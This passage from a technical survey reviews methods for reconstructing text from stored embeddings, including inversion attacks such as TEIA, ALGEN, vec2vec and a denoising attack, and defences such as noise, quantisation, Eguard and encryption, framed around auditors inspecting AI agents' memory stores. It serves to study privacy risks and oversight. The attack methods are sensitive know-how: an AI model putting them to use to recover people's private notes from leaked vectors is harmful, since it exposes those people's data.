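One published reconstruction shows how Zero2Text can be both useful and misleading. The original text describes BACnet as a communication protocol mainly used in building automation and heating. The reconstruction gets the name and purpose right, but adds that BACnet is the most widely used protocol in the building industry, which the original doesn't say. The method also outputs only ASCII characters, so it can't correctly reproduce accented names such as João.

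### Training a reader while the encoder is still there

ZSInvert and Zero2Text don't work once the encoder is unavailable. Another option is to make all the encoder queries in advance. In *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Xiao (2026) embedded 2 million texts with each of three encoders and trained a separate inverter for each. Once trained, each inverter needs only a stored vector to reconstruct text.

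GEIA's decoder already worked that way, but Xiao's model fills in all positions at once instead of writing from left to right. In training, it receives a 32-token text with some tokens masked, together with the text's embedding, and learns to restore the missing tokens. Each token stays visible with probability $e^{-5t}$, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. At $t=0.5$, about 8% remain visible, so the model has to get nearly everything from the embedding. To read a stored vector, it starts with 32 masks, predicts every token, and revises the result over eight passes.

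The embedding enters the network at every layer, where it adjusts the scale and offset of the values passing through:

$$\mathrm{AdaLN}(h)=\gamma(e,t)\odot\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}+\beta(e,t)$$

The fraction standardizes the layer's values $h$ by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Two small networks compute the multipliers $\gamma$ and the offsets $\beta$ from the embedding and $t$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. The embedding of a note about a payment would therefore push every layer towards words about payments.

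The model can also mask its least certain tokens again and re-predict them. Masking 5% after each pass raised the share of correct tokens from 65% to 68%, while masking 20% lowered it to 64% because too many correct tokens were lost. An overseer could use the same certainty values to see which words in a reconstruction are guesses, though nobody has yet tested whether the values are reliable enough for that.

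Xiao's headline result of 76 to 81% of tokens correct, depending on the encoder, comes from texts the model had trained on. Xiao warns in the paper against reading these figures as test results, but gives the 81.3% in a blog post without that warning. The best exact-match rate in the paper is 13.1%. Xiao also reconstructed one sentence in ten languages and compared the reconstructions' embeddings with the target embeddings. The average similarity was between 0.56 and 0.72, lower than for the first drafts in Vec2Text. For two of the three encoders, the best average came from filling in the tokens from left to right, which gives up the method's main advantage.

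Xiao attributes the weak results to the model never checking whether its text produces the target vector. Vec2Text's corrector also did far worse without re-embedding. Xiao suggests adding a correction step that uses a local imitation of the encoder.

### Working from old notes and their vectors

If an encoder disappears without warning, the overseer may still have some texts and the vectors the encoder made from them. An agent's logs could supply these pairs if they record the exact text that the agent's software embedded. The overseer can then use the pairs to read other vectors in the store whose texts are missing.

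Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, or TEIA, used 8,000 leaked pairs to build a stand-in for the missing encoder. They took a public encoder and trained a small adapter on top of it, so that its output resembled the leaked vectors. For a batch of $N$ leaked texts, the training lowers

$$\mathrm{MSE}(E_P,E_S)+\frac{1}{N^2}\big\|Q_P-Q_S\big\|_F^2$$

where $E_P$ holds the leaked vectors and $E_S$ the stand-in's vectors for the same texts. The first term is the average squared difference between them. $Q_P$ and $Q_S$ are tables of the cosine similarities between every two texts in the batch, so the second term makes the stand-in agree with the original about which texts are alike. Huang and colleagues could then embed as many other texts as they liked with the stand-in and train a GEIA-style decoder on them. A further network tried to tell the stand-in's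 vectors from the leaked ones, and the stand-in learned to make that harder.

Across three victim encoders and three kinds of text, the attack's ROUGE-L scores were between 10 and 22, compared with 5 to 15 for a decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone. With 2,000 leaked pairs, the attack did about half as well as one that could embed the extra texts with the real encoder. It needed 16,000 pairs to match that attack.

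The results look far better on hospital notes. Using 4,000 leaked pairs and the first sentence of each note, Huang and colleagues report recovering 99% of ages and sexes and 79% of diseases. These sentences follow a pattern, such as "59 year-old male with a history of", so the decoder has little left to fill in. In the published examples, each reconstruction matches the original except for one or two synonyms, such as "past" for "history" or "worsening" for "increasing". The method trains on copies of the leaked texts that a language model has slightly reworded, so the decoder may have been repeating notes it had seen in training. On this evidence, an auditor shouldn't expect the method to recover 99% of ages from new notes.

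Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, found that an attacker who keeps the decoder fixed and translates the vectors needs fewer pairs. They trained one decoder on 150,000 public texts to invert their own local encoder, which took three hours on one graphics card and required nothing from the victim. To read a stored vector, they multiply it by a matrix $W$ that maps it into the local encoder's space, and the decoder turns the result into text. Zero2Text maps in the opposite direction, from the local space to the target's.

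The pairs determine the matrix. The reader embeds the known texts with the local encoder and looks for the $W$ that brings the victim's vectors closest to the local ones:

$$\min_W\sum_{i=1}^{b}\big\|e_A^{i}-e_V^{i}W\big\|^2,\qquad W=\big(E_V^{\top}E_V\big)^{-1}E_V^{\top}E_A$$

Here $e_V^i$ is the victim encoder's vector for text $i$, $e_A^i$ is the local encoder's vector for the same text, and $b$ is the number of pairs. ALGEN's formula requires the matching texts, because $E_A$ can't be computed without them. The pairs can equally come from a leak, a log or past queries. Raelijohn and colleagues, however, list ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, plus queries to the encoder.

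| Available to the reader | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random vectors in place of real ones | 7 |
| 1 pair | about 10 |
| 30 pairs | over 20 |
| 1,000 pairs | 38–46 |
| Vectors from the reader's own encoder, with no translation | 54 |

The range for 1,000 pairs covers six encoders, including two from OpenAI with scores of 41. With 1,000 pairs, the decoder therefore achieved most of what it could have with perfect translation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the decoder is now the bottleneck, so a better one should raise the scores without more pairs.

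The paper also describes a single pair as enough for a partly successful attack, which the formula makes doubtful. With fewer pairs than there are numbers in a vector, the inverse above doesn't exist, and the usual substitute picks the smallest matrix that fits. For one known text with vectors $v$ and $a$, any stored vector $x$ then becomes

$$xW=\frac{x\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,a$$

With only one known text, the translated vector is always a multiple of $a$, that text's local vector, so the decoder receives the same direction whatever the agent wrote. The multiple can indicate at most how similar the hidden note is to the known text. The score of 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, mostly reflects common English words. With 30 pairs, the translated vectors can vary in 30 directions, which is enough to tell many topics apart.

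Even with 1,000 pairs, ALGEN recovers few details. Chen and colleagues used a program to find named entities in the original and reconstructed texts, then measured how well they matched. The F1 score was between 20 and 24 overall, and only 11 to 15 for dates. An auditor would often learn that a note concerned a payment, but would seldom learn the date.

Performance also drops when the decoder was trained on a different kind of text. Training the decoder on another web collection lowered ROUGE-L on web search passages by about a quarter, to between 15 and 22. ALGEN scored between 14 and 16 in Kim and colleagues' tests, where the pairs also came from a different collection. Pairs from the agent's own logs should avoid part of this problem.

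A reconstruction may be in a different language from the original text. ALGEN produced "a chemical compound composed of carbon" from the vector of a French definition, "un composé organique qui ne contient que du carbone". The English is convenient for an English-speaking overseer, but it omits "organic" and "only", which changes the meaning.

### Translating vectors without any pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed the need for pairs. Their method, vec2vec, uses a large set of vectors from an unknown encoder, without access to that encoder or any of the texts. The reader only needs to know the language of the texts and have another encoder and ordinary text in that language. Vec2vec learns to translate the unknown vectors into the other encoder's space, where the reader can apply existing tools.

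A vector can be read without its encoder because different encoders tend to place the same texts close together, even though they assign different numbers to each text. In either space, notes about payments form one cluster and notes about holidays another, and the payment cluster is closer to invoices than to recipes. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the idea that well-trained models converge on one such arrangement. Jha and colleagues conjecture a stronger version, that a model can learn to translate between the spaces without being shown any pairs of vectors that encode the same text.

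Vec2vec consists of several small networks. An input adapter $A_1$ takes vectors from the unknown encoder into a shared space, a common network $T$ processes them, and an output adapter $B_2$ produces vectors for the known encoder. Another pair of adapters does the reverse:

$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1,\qquad F_2=B_1\circ T\circ A_2$$

The training sets the translator against other networks, called discriminators, that try to tell translated vectors from real ones. The translator improves until they can't. This makes the output look realistic, but a payment note could still end up with a perfectly realistic vector for a recipe. Further losses therefore constrain the translation. One is cycle consistency, which requires a vector to return to where it started after a trip to the other space and back:

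$$\mathcal{L}_{CC}=\mathbb{E}_x\big\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\big\|^2+\mathbb{E}_y\big\|F_1(F_2(y))-y\big\|^2$$

Here $x$ is a vector from the unknown encoder and $y$ is one from the known encoder. Another loss requires notes that were close together before translation to stay close together afterwards. In a test with one pair of encoders, removing either loss lowered the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

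Jha and colleagues counted a match as correct if the translated vector was closer to the true vector of its text than to those of 8,191 other texts. They trained on a million passages per encoder, with no passages shared between encoders. For encoders built on different underlying models, the share of correct matches ranged from 82 to 100% on passages similar to the training data, and the average cosine similarity to the true vector ranged from 0.74 to 0.87. On hospital records, the share of correct matches ranged from 1 to 60%.

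Jha and colleagues first tested what the translated vectors reveal by classifying them. They embedded the name of each topic or disease with the known encoder and picked the name closest to each vector. For tweets in 19 topics, this found a correct topic 24 to 38% of the time. Untranslated vectors from a single encoder scored about the same, so translation lost almost no accuracy, but the classifier itself was weak. For hospital records, they chose from 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one of ten guesses was right. Between encoders built on different models, the success rate was 9 to 36%, compared with 76 to 100% when the records and labels came from the same encoder. Without translation, the rate was 3 to 20%, so translation helped on the most sensitive data, but often only slightly.

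They also tried to recover text from 50 Enron emails by running a search similar to ZSInvert's on the translated vectors. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they found that the results revealed information about 80% of the emails for the best pair of encoders. The search reconstructed "The following expense report is ready for approval" as "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec". Another reconstruction included the name John from a message about trades. The researchers say that some results also disclosed company names, dates and financial information, but they describe the inversions as imperfect.

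No experiment in the paper recovers full wording, probably because the translated vectors are not accurate enough. A translated vector with a similarity of 0.8 to the true one contains an error far larger than a wrong date or town would cause, so a method that matched it perfectly would produce a different text. The overseer also can't check a reconstruction by re-embedding it, because the correct note would score about 0.8 against the translated vector and a note with the wrong supplier might score just as well.

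A single agent may also take a long time to store enough vectors. In one test, 1% of matches were correct with 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, and 81% were correct with 50,000. An agent that stores a hundred notes a day would need more than a year to reach 50,000. The overseer would also have a harder task than Jha and colleagues, who trained their translators for tweets and hospital records on the unknown encoder's vectors for Wikipedia-based passages. The overseer has only vectors of the agent's notes, and would have to find ordinary text that resembles those notes.

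Training vec2vec is also unstable, and Jha and colleagues had to pick the best of several runs. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the competing networks with a single matrix and a few geometric steps. The method groups the vectors in each space into clusters and uses the cluster centres as landmarks. To find out which landmarks correspond, it looks for the pairing $\pi$ that makes the two tables of similarities agree best:

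$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

$S^A_{ij}$ is the similarity between clusters $i$ and $j$ in one space, and $S^B_{ij}$ is the corresponding similarity in the other. If payments are close to invoices and far from holidays in both spaces, a pairing that preserves these relations scores higher. The method then describes each vector by its similarities to the landmarks, which makes vectors comparable across the two spaces. It matches each vector with the average of its nearest neighbours in the other space, computes the rotation that best aligns these rough pairs, and repeats the matching with the improved rotation 50 to 100 times.

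Mini-vec2vec runs on an ordinary processor with about 60,000 vectors, and Dar reports that it aligns spaces as well as vec2vec or better. Because the translation takes little compute and is repeatable, an auditor could run it several times and check whether the results agree. The original wording is no easier to recover, since the translated vector is still an approximation.

### What each kind of access allows

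| Method | Needed from the original encoder | Training | What researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Live queries, about 3,200 per text with the widest search | Millions of texts for each encoder | Exact wording of many short passages |
| ZSInvert | Live queries, perhaps 250,000 per text | One correction model for all encoders | Topic, some names and numbers |
| Zero2Text | Live queries, about 2,180 per text | None | Topic, some names and short phrases |
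| Masked diffusion | 2 million texts with their vectors, made in advance | One model for each encoder | Some wording, at most 13% exact |
| TEIA | Thousands of texts with their vectors | Adapter and decoder for each encoder | Topic, and facts in formulaic notes |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 texts with their vectors | One decoder, then a matrix for each encoder | Topic, a minority of names and dates |
| vec2vec | At least 50,000 vectors, no texts | Translator for each pair of encoders | Topic, some attributes and names |
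| Encoder identification | Search results | None | Name of the encoder, no text |

The right method depends on why the auditor lacks the original encoder. If a supplier altered it, the auditor can't use the current version to test guesses about older notes, but logged notes from before the change can be paired with their stored vectors for use in ALGEN. If a supplier withholds the encoder, the auditor may be able to create pairs by asking the agent to remember a thousand prepared texts and then exporting the new vectors. This works only if the agent's software stores the texts as given, and many agents summarise before saving. An auditor who has only an export can use vec2vec, but it will probably do no more than help sort the records by subject.

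A planned retirement of the encoder is much easier to handle. A company that runs the encoder itself can keep a copy of the weights, and every method in the table stays available. A company that rents it can embed a large collection of texts before the shutdown and save each text with its vector. At the listed price of OpenAI's ada-002, embedding 2 million texts of 32 tokens costs about $6.40, and the vectors would take up 12 gigabytes. Some of those texts should be the agent's own notes, because every method that learns from examples did worse on unfamiliar text. The saved pairs could also be used to train better inverters developed later.

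## Do noise, compression and encryption make vectors unreadable?

A little random noise stopped Vec2Text almost completely in its first test and barely affected search. Morris and colleagues added a random amount to every number in a GTR embedding:

$$f_{\text{noisy}}(x)=f(x)+\lambda\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The entries of $\varepsilon$ come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so $\lambda$ sets the typical size of the change. The researchers ran ten rounds of correction on texts of up to 32 tokens. They measured search quality on the BEIR collections with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

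| Noise scale $\lambda$ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | BLEU of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

At a noise scale of 0.01, search lost about 2% of its quality, while BLEU fell to 13% of its former value. At 0.1, search also stopped working. (The paper's main text reports that search still works at 0.1 with a 10% loss in BLEU, but its table shows this result at 0.001.) Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five collections and also found the best balance at 0.01.

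Search still works on noisy vectors because only the noise in the direction of the question's vector affects a note's similarity to the question. For a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, noise of 0.01 on each number moves the vector by about $0.01\times\sqrt{768}\approx 0.28$ in total, but changes its similarity to any one question by only about 0.01. Two notes that scored 0.80 and 0.70 will almost always stay in that order. Inversion depends on much smaller differences. If a note with the wrong name has a similarity of 0.998 to the right one, their vectors are only 0.063 apart, less than a quarter of the distance the noise moved the target vector.

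### Noise on both sides of the comparison

Vec2Text's corrector works from the difference between the target vector and the draft's vector. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, point out that this difference contains two lots of noise if the encoder adds fresh noise to everything it returns:

$$e-\hat e=\big(f(x)-f(\hat x)\big)+(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per number. The variances of independent errors add even when one error is subtracted from the other, so the noise in the difference has variance $2\sigma^2$ in each number. With 768 numbers and $\sigma=0.01$, the noise has a length of about 0.39. As the draft improves, the useful part of the difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the corrector eventually responds mostly to noise. Morris and colleagues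 also trained their corrector only on clean vectors, so it never learned to ignore such errors.

A reader can avoid most of the doubling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who submits the same text repeatedly can estimate its clean vector by averaging the answers. Ten submissions would reduce the length of the noise in the difference from 0.39 to about 0.29. An overseer who runs the encoder can get the draft's vector without noise. The noise in the stored vector remains in both cases, because the store holds only one copy.

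That remaining noise changes how an overseer has to check a reconstruction. Even the correct note will have a similarity of only about 0.96 to its stored vector, so a threshold near 1 would reject it. But the overseer can still compare candidates. If exactly one of the notes $x$ and $x'$ is correct, and the encoder gives clean vectors of length 1 for both, choosing the closer one is right with probability

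$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For "Marta" and "Maria", 0.063 apart, this gives $\Phi(3.16)$, or about one error in 1,300 comparisons. In a note four times as long, changing the name might move the vector only a quarter as far, and the overseer would be right just 79% of the time. So noise strong enough to defeat the 2023 attack may still let an auditor with a staff list pick out the right name in a short note.

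### Training a denoiser without clean vectors

Wang and colleagues built an attack called DAEI, which removes some of the noise before inversion. Their attacker can submit texts to the noisy encoder and knows that the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed). If the attacker doesn't also know $\sigma$, they can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times.

The denoiser is a network $h$ that takes a noisy vector $y=z+\varepsilon$ and estimates the clean vector $z$. Normally, training would compare $h(y)$ with $z$, which this attacker doesn't have. Comparing it with $y$ instead would teach the network to copy its input, noise included. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a statistical result from 1981, corrects for that copying:

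$$\mathcal L=\|h(y)-y\|^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y)-d\sigma^2$$

The divergence, $\mathrm{div}\,h(y)$, is the sum of the rates at which each output number changes with the matching input number. For a network that copies its input, each rate is 1, so the divergence is $d$, the number of entries in the vector, and the middle term penalises this. For Gaussian noise, the average of $\mathcal L$ equals the average squared distance between $h(y)$ and the unseen $z$.

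An example with a single number shows why this works. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the noisy values have an average square of 4, and the denoiser multiplies its input by a constant $a$. The average loss is then $4(1-a)^2+2a-1$. Leaving the input unchanged ($a=1$) gives a loss of 1, the noise variance. The lowest loss is 0.75, at $a=0.75$, which the attacker can find knowing only the noisy values and $\sigma$. Someone who could see the clean values would choose the same $a$, because their average square is 3, so 3/4 of the variation is signal.

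Computing the full divergence would be slow for a large network, so DAEI estimates it by nudging the input in a few random directions. It then trains a Vec2Text inverter on the denoised vectors, adjusts the denoiser and inverter together, and finally trains a corrector that sees denoised versions of both the target and the draft. Up to 7 million training texts came from Wikipedia, web pages and a question-and-answer site. The main test used 32-token texts from the same sources, with $\sigma=0.01$.

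| Method | GTR: BLEU | GTR: token F1 | GTE: BLEU | GTE: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean vectors | 62.5 | 87 | 43.9 | 76 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors, tested on noisy ones | 13.5 | 50 | 8.5 | 32 |
| Vec2Text trained and tested on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Denoiser and inverter trained separately | 36.2 | 72 | 26.9 | 59 |
| Full DAEI | 48.8 | 77 | 31.5 | 63 |

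Wang and colleagues report a 154% improvement in BLEU on GTR, from 19.2 to 48.8. The higher score is 78% of their score on clean vectors and means that many phrases survive, though most passages probably still contain errors. They don't report exact-match rates or separate scores for names. Their score on clean vectors is also far below the 97.3 that Vec2Text reached in 2023, so it may be possible to recover more from noisy vectors than these figures show.

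Recovery varied widely on other kinds of text. DAEI's BLEU score on GTR was 72 for a set of harmful chatbot prompts and 51 for Python code, but only 8 for news articles, where even clean vectors gave just 10. Recovery fell gradually as noise increased. A model trained at a noise level of 0.01 still scored 40 BLEU at twice that level.

The denoiser can't add information about the text, because its only input is the noisy vector. Vec2Text had access to the same noisy vectors in training and scored only 19.2. Much of the information that noise seemed to have destroyed in 2023 was therefore still in the vectors, in a form the inverter had not learned to decode. An overseer with access to the encoder could go further than DAEI by creating pairs of clean and noisy vectors and training a denoiser directly on them.

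### The most that noise can leave behind

Information theory sets a ceiling on what any method could recover. For a clean vector of length 1 with $d$ numbers, the noisy version can carry at most

$$I\le\frac d2\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{d\sigma^2}\right)$$

bits about the text. This is Shannon's formula for a noisy channel. In the best case, the signal is spread evenly over all 768 numbers, giving each a variance of 1/768, or about 0.0013. Noise of 0.01 has a variance of 0.0001, so the signal is 13 times as strong. Each number can then carry about 1.9 bits, and the whole vector about 1,460. A 32-token passage needs at most 480.

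Noise at this level therefore doesn't guarantee that the text is unrecoverable. But the bound also doesn't show that the vector encodes the text, because the bound would be the same for an encoder that recorded only the topic.

The ceiling is also lower for shorter vectors. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, noisy GTR vectors had an average similarity of 0.918 to the clean ones, but the formula for unit vectors predicts 0.964. This suggests the clean vectors had a length of about 0.64. That would lower the ceiling to roughly 1,020 bits, which is still twice what the passage needs.

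At a noise scale of 0.1, a unit vector can carry at most 68 bits, enough for four or five arbitrary tokens, but search no longer works. The limit drops below 480 bits at a scale of about 0.03, which Morris and colleagues didn't test. A routine note takes fewer bits to encode than the same number of arbitrary tokens, so a capable decoder might in principle reconstruct one even at 0.03.

### Rounding the numbers

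Quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits, also changes the vectors slightly, and many stores use it just to save space. Seputis and colleagues tested two ways of reducing each number to 8 bits. The simpler one scales the vector so that its largest number becomes 127, rounds everything to whole numbers, and scales it back when the vector is needed:

$$q=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127}{\max(e)}\,e\right),\qquad \hat e=\frac{\max(e)}{127}\,q$$

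If the largest number is 0.127, each step is 0.001, and an entry of 0.0364 becomes 0.036. The other method also shifts the numbers so that the range from smallest to largest fits the available whole numbers. The two methods gave nearly identical results, and the table shows those of the simpler one.

| Collection | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
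| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora (questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact (science) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

When Seputis and colleagues quantised the vectors, search performance hardly changed, but the BLEU score for text reconstructed from ArguAna fell by two thirds. They used the public GTR inverter, which had never been trained on quantised vectors.

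The size of this drop is puzzling. With steps of 0.001, the typical rounding error is about 0.0003, well below the noise level of 0.001 that lowered Vec2Text's BLEU score by only a tenth in 2023. Even if one number accounted for the entire length of a unit vector, the typical error would be only 0.0023. An inverter might be unusually sensitive to rounding errors, which aren't Gaussian, but some other difference in how the experiment handled the vectors could also explain the drop. An overseer should measure the effect on known notes before concluding that a quantised store is unreadable.

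Quantised vectors can still have enough capacity to hold the text. At 8 bits per number, a vector of 768 numbers holds 6,144 bits, about 13 times what 32 tokens need. Even at one bit per number, it would hold 768 bits, which is still more than they need. Seputis and colleagues expect that an inverter trained on quantised vectors, or a denoising step, could recover part of the lost detail.

Zhuang and colleagues had already studied a different form of quantisation, retraining Vec2Text for each system they tested. According to Seputis and colleagues, Zhuang's team also found that it reduced reconstruction while preserving search. Retraining alone may therefore not be enough to recover text from quantised vectors. It was not enough for vectors with Gaussian noise either, until Wang and colleagues added a denoiser, so a low score from a retrained Vec2Text is weak evidence that rounding has erased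 the wording.

### Removing the text with a second network

Noise and rounding affect everything in a vector alike. Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, instead train a network to remove the information that reveals the text and keep what the application needs. The network is a 24-layer transformer that turns each embedding $e$ into a protected vector $\hat e$. Its training lowers the mutual information between the text and the new vector:

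$$I(x;\hat e)=H(x)-H(x\mid\hat e)$$

$H(x)$ is the uncertainty about the text before seeing the vector, and $H(x\mid\hat e)$ is the uncertainty afterwards. If a note could be any of 1,024 equally likely texts, the uncertainty is 10 bits. If the vector narrows the possibilities to four, 2 bits remain, and the mutual information is 8 bits.

Nobody can compute this directly for real language, so Eguard estimates it. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress text and restore it, first turns the text into a vector $z$. Another network, $S$, then learns to give real pairs of $z$ and $\hat e$ higher scores than mismatched ones:

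$$\hat I=\mathbb E_{\text{real pairs}}[S(z,\hat e)]-\log\mathbb E_{\text{mismatched pairs}}\big[e^{S(z,\hat e)}\big]$$

If $S$ can't distinguish the two kinds of pairs, the estimate is zero. The protecting network is trained to lower the estimate while still doing well on a chosen task, such as classifying sentiment. Another term keeps antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", from ending up with similar vectors.

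This can work in principle because search needs far less information than reconstructing the text. Picking one note out of a million takes 20 bits, while spelling out 32 tokens takes up to 480. But $\hat I$ is only a lower bound on the true mutual information, and it falls short when $S$ misses a connection between the text and the vector. A low estimate may therefore mean either that the vector no longer contains the text or that $S$ failed to detect it.

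The attacker in these tests has the protected vectors and similar text for training, and uses a GPT-2 decoder. On sentiment data embedded with a T5 model, the protection reduced the attacker's token F1 from 94 to about 5. Sentiment classification accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.8%, and accuracy at matching questions in another dataset fell from 96.9% to 96.7%.

*Eguard* extends an earlier paper, *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tested two attackers with access to the defence. One trained its decoder on protected vectors and reached an F1 of about 6. The other trained a network to turn protected vectors back into the original ones and recovered less than 8% of tokens. These low scores are weaker evidence of protection than they seem, because neither attacker re-embedded its drafts to correct them, the step responsible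 for nearly all of Vec2Text's exact matches.

Eguard's protection also depends on the encoder. Both privacy and task accuracy declined when the network was trained on one encoder's vectors and used on another's.

An overseer could still use vectors protected by Eguard for the kind of task its network was trained to preserve. For example, a sentiment classifier still works on them. But Eguard has no key that restores the original vectors, and the failed attempt to reverse it doesn't show whether the missing wording has been destroyed or is only hard to extract.

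### Storing questions in place of notes

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (September 2026) describes a defence that stores embeddings of ten possible searches for a document instead of the document's own embedding. A language model writes questions and search phrases that someone might use to find the document. The software sorts these into ten groups by similarity, picks one from each group at random, and stores their embeddings in shuffled order. A separate table links each vector to its document.

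For the note about Marta, one of the ten questions might be "Who approved the Lisbon printing payment?" A search for the approver would find the note through that question. But someone who inverted the question's vector perfectly would recover only the question, which doesn't include Marta's name or the amount.

The paper assumes an attacker who works for the storage provider or has stolen its vectors, and who can send any text to the encoder. It tested Vec2Text on ten collections and measured recovery with ROUGE-1, which averaged 0.91 without protection, 0.40 with noise of 0.01, and 0.27 with shadow queries. NDCG@10, a measure of retrieval quality, changed by between −0.07 and +0.04, depending on the collection.

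Vec2Text probably recovered most of the shadow queries from the stored vectors, despite its score of 0.27. In the paper's measurements, the shadow queries themselves have an average ROUGE-1 of about 0.28 against their documents, so a perfect reading of every query would have scored about the same. The protection comes from the document content that the queries leave out.

Together, the ten queries reveal more, containing on average between 48 and 80% of a document's tokens, depending on the collection. An attacker who knew the defence and tried to combine the queries for one document raised the average ROUGE-1 to 0.34. An overseer with the linking table knows which vectors belong together, and can open the original document if the company still has it. If the document is gone, no inversion method can recover details that the queries left out from these vectors.

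### Protections that a key can undo

Other defences keep all the information but hide it behind a secret. Zhuang and colleagues proposed a transformation of the vectors that is secret to each user and leaves search rankings unchanged. They assumed an attacker who has the stored vectors and an inverter trained on ordinary embeddings, but not the secret. The *Shadow Queries* paper describes the transformation as multiplying every vector by a secret number, and notes that an attacker can cancel this by scaling each vector back to length 1. For example, a secret factor of 5 turns (0.6, 0.8) into (3, 4). The attacker can calculate that the new vector has length 5 and divide by 5 to recover the original.

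A secret rotation would be harder to cancel. If $Q$ is a rotation matrix, then

$$(Qa)\cdot(Qb)=a\cdot b$$

so every similarity stays the same and search works as before. In two dimensions, a quarter turn takes the note at (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6) and the question at (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is still 0.96. An inverter trained on unrotated vectors would misread all of them, but an overseer who knows $Q$ can reverse the rotation exactly by multiplying by its transpose.

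Rotation protects against someone who has only a few vectors and doesn't know the key. An attacker with 768 known texts and their rotated vectors could solve for $Q$ directly, provided the vectors point in sufficiently different directions. Even without known texts, an attacker might be able to recover $Q$ from a large store. Mini-vec2vec estimates a rotation between two encoders' spaces from their geometry, and here the attacker could use the same encoder on both sides, which should make the match easier.

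A good cipher turns a vector into data that looks uniformly random to anyone without the key, so encryption leaves no such geometry to exploit. It also prevents ordinary search on the server, because similar notes no longer have similar stored values. The software can decrypt the vectors before searching, or use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier proposal for comparing text embeddings this way.

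*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack by someone who has the encrypted records but no key. The attacker converts the encrypted data into a vector the size of those from OpenAI's ada-002 and runs Vec2Text on it. In a related experiment, a small Llama chat model given such vectors produced grammatical text unrelated to the original. Random vectors also produced fluent text, and decoding the same random vector repeatedly gave passages with very different meanings.

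An overseer who didn't know a store was encrypted could mistake such text for an agent's notes. Decoding the same record several times, or decoding a random vector for comparison, would help expose the mistake. An overseer with access to the encoder could also re-embed the text and see that its vector was far from the stored one.

With the key, an overseer can decrypt the embedding and use any inversion method that would have worked before encryption. Noise and rounding can't be reversed this way if the software keeps only the altered vectors. But if the software generates the noise from a secret seed and keeps the seed, the overseer can regenerate the noise and subtract it. A company that wants to keep out thieves and still inspect its agents' memories would do better to encrypt the vectors than to add noise it can't remove. An outside auditor would also need the key to decrypt the vectors.

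## What would inversion add to the oversight of today's agent memories?

An overseer with full access to an agent's memory seldom needs inversion today, because most memory systems store readable text along with the embeddings. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the vector database as the dominant form of memory outside the model. The agent's software adds the text of the nearest records to the model's prompt. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the most common pattern is for every record to contain the text, its embedding, and details such as a timestamp and an importance score.

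Inversion could still help if the text is missing, or if the overseer suspects that a vector doesn't belong to the text stored with it. Simpler methods also work in many of those cases.

### What memory systems store

Mem0 is an open-source memory layer that developers add to their own agents. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a language model extracts facts from each exchange and the system looks up similar memories by their embeddings. The model then adds the new fact, merges it into an old memory, deletes an old memory that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. According to Mem0's documentation, automatic extraction now only adds facts, and developers update or delete memories explicitly.

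By default, Mem0 stores a language model's summary of what the user writes, not a transcript. If a user writes "I prefer aisle seats", it stores "User prefers aisle seats". A perfect inversion of that memory's vector would therefore return the summary, not the user's words.

The documentation describes an SQL database, which stores data in tables, for the facts and a separate vector database for the embeddings. But MongoDB describes a setup in which Mem0 keeps the text and the embedding in the same collection. An auditor who asks for a copy of the vector database might therefore get every fact in readable form from one company and only numbers from another.

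Letta is an agent framework that grew out of the MemGPT research project. According to Letta's *Passages*, each record includes the text, the embedding, and the encoder's name and settings. Letta's *Searching & Querying* explains that an agent searching its memory receives the stored text, and that the hosted service uses the vector store turbopuffer. turbopuffer can also compute the embeddings itself, and according to its *Embedding*, it always stores the source text when it does.

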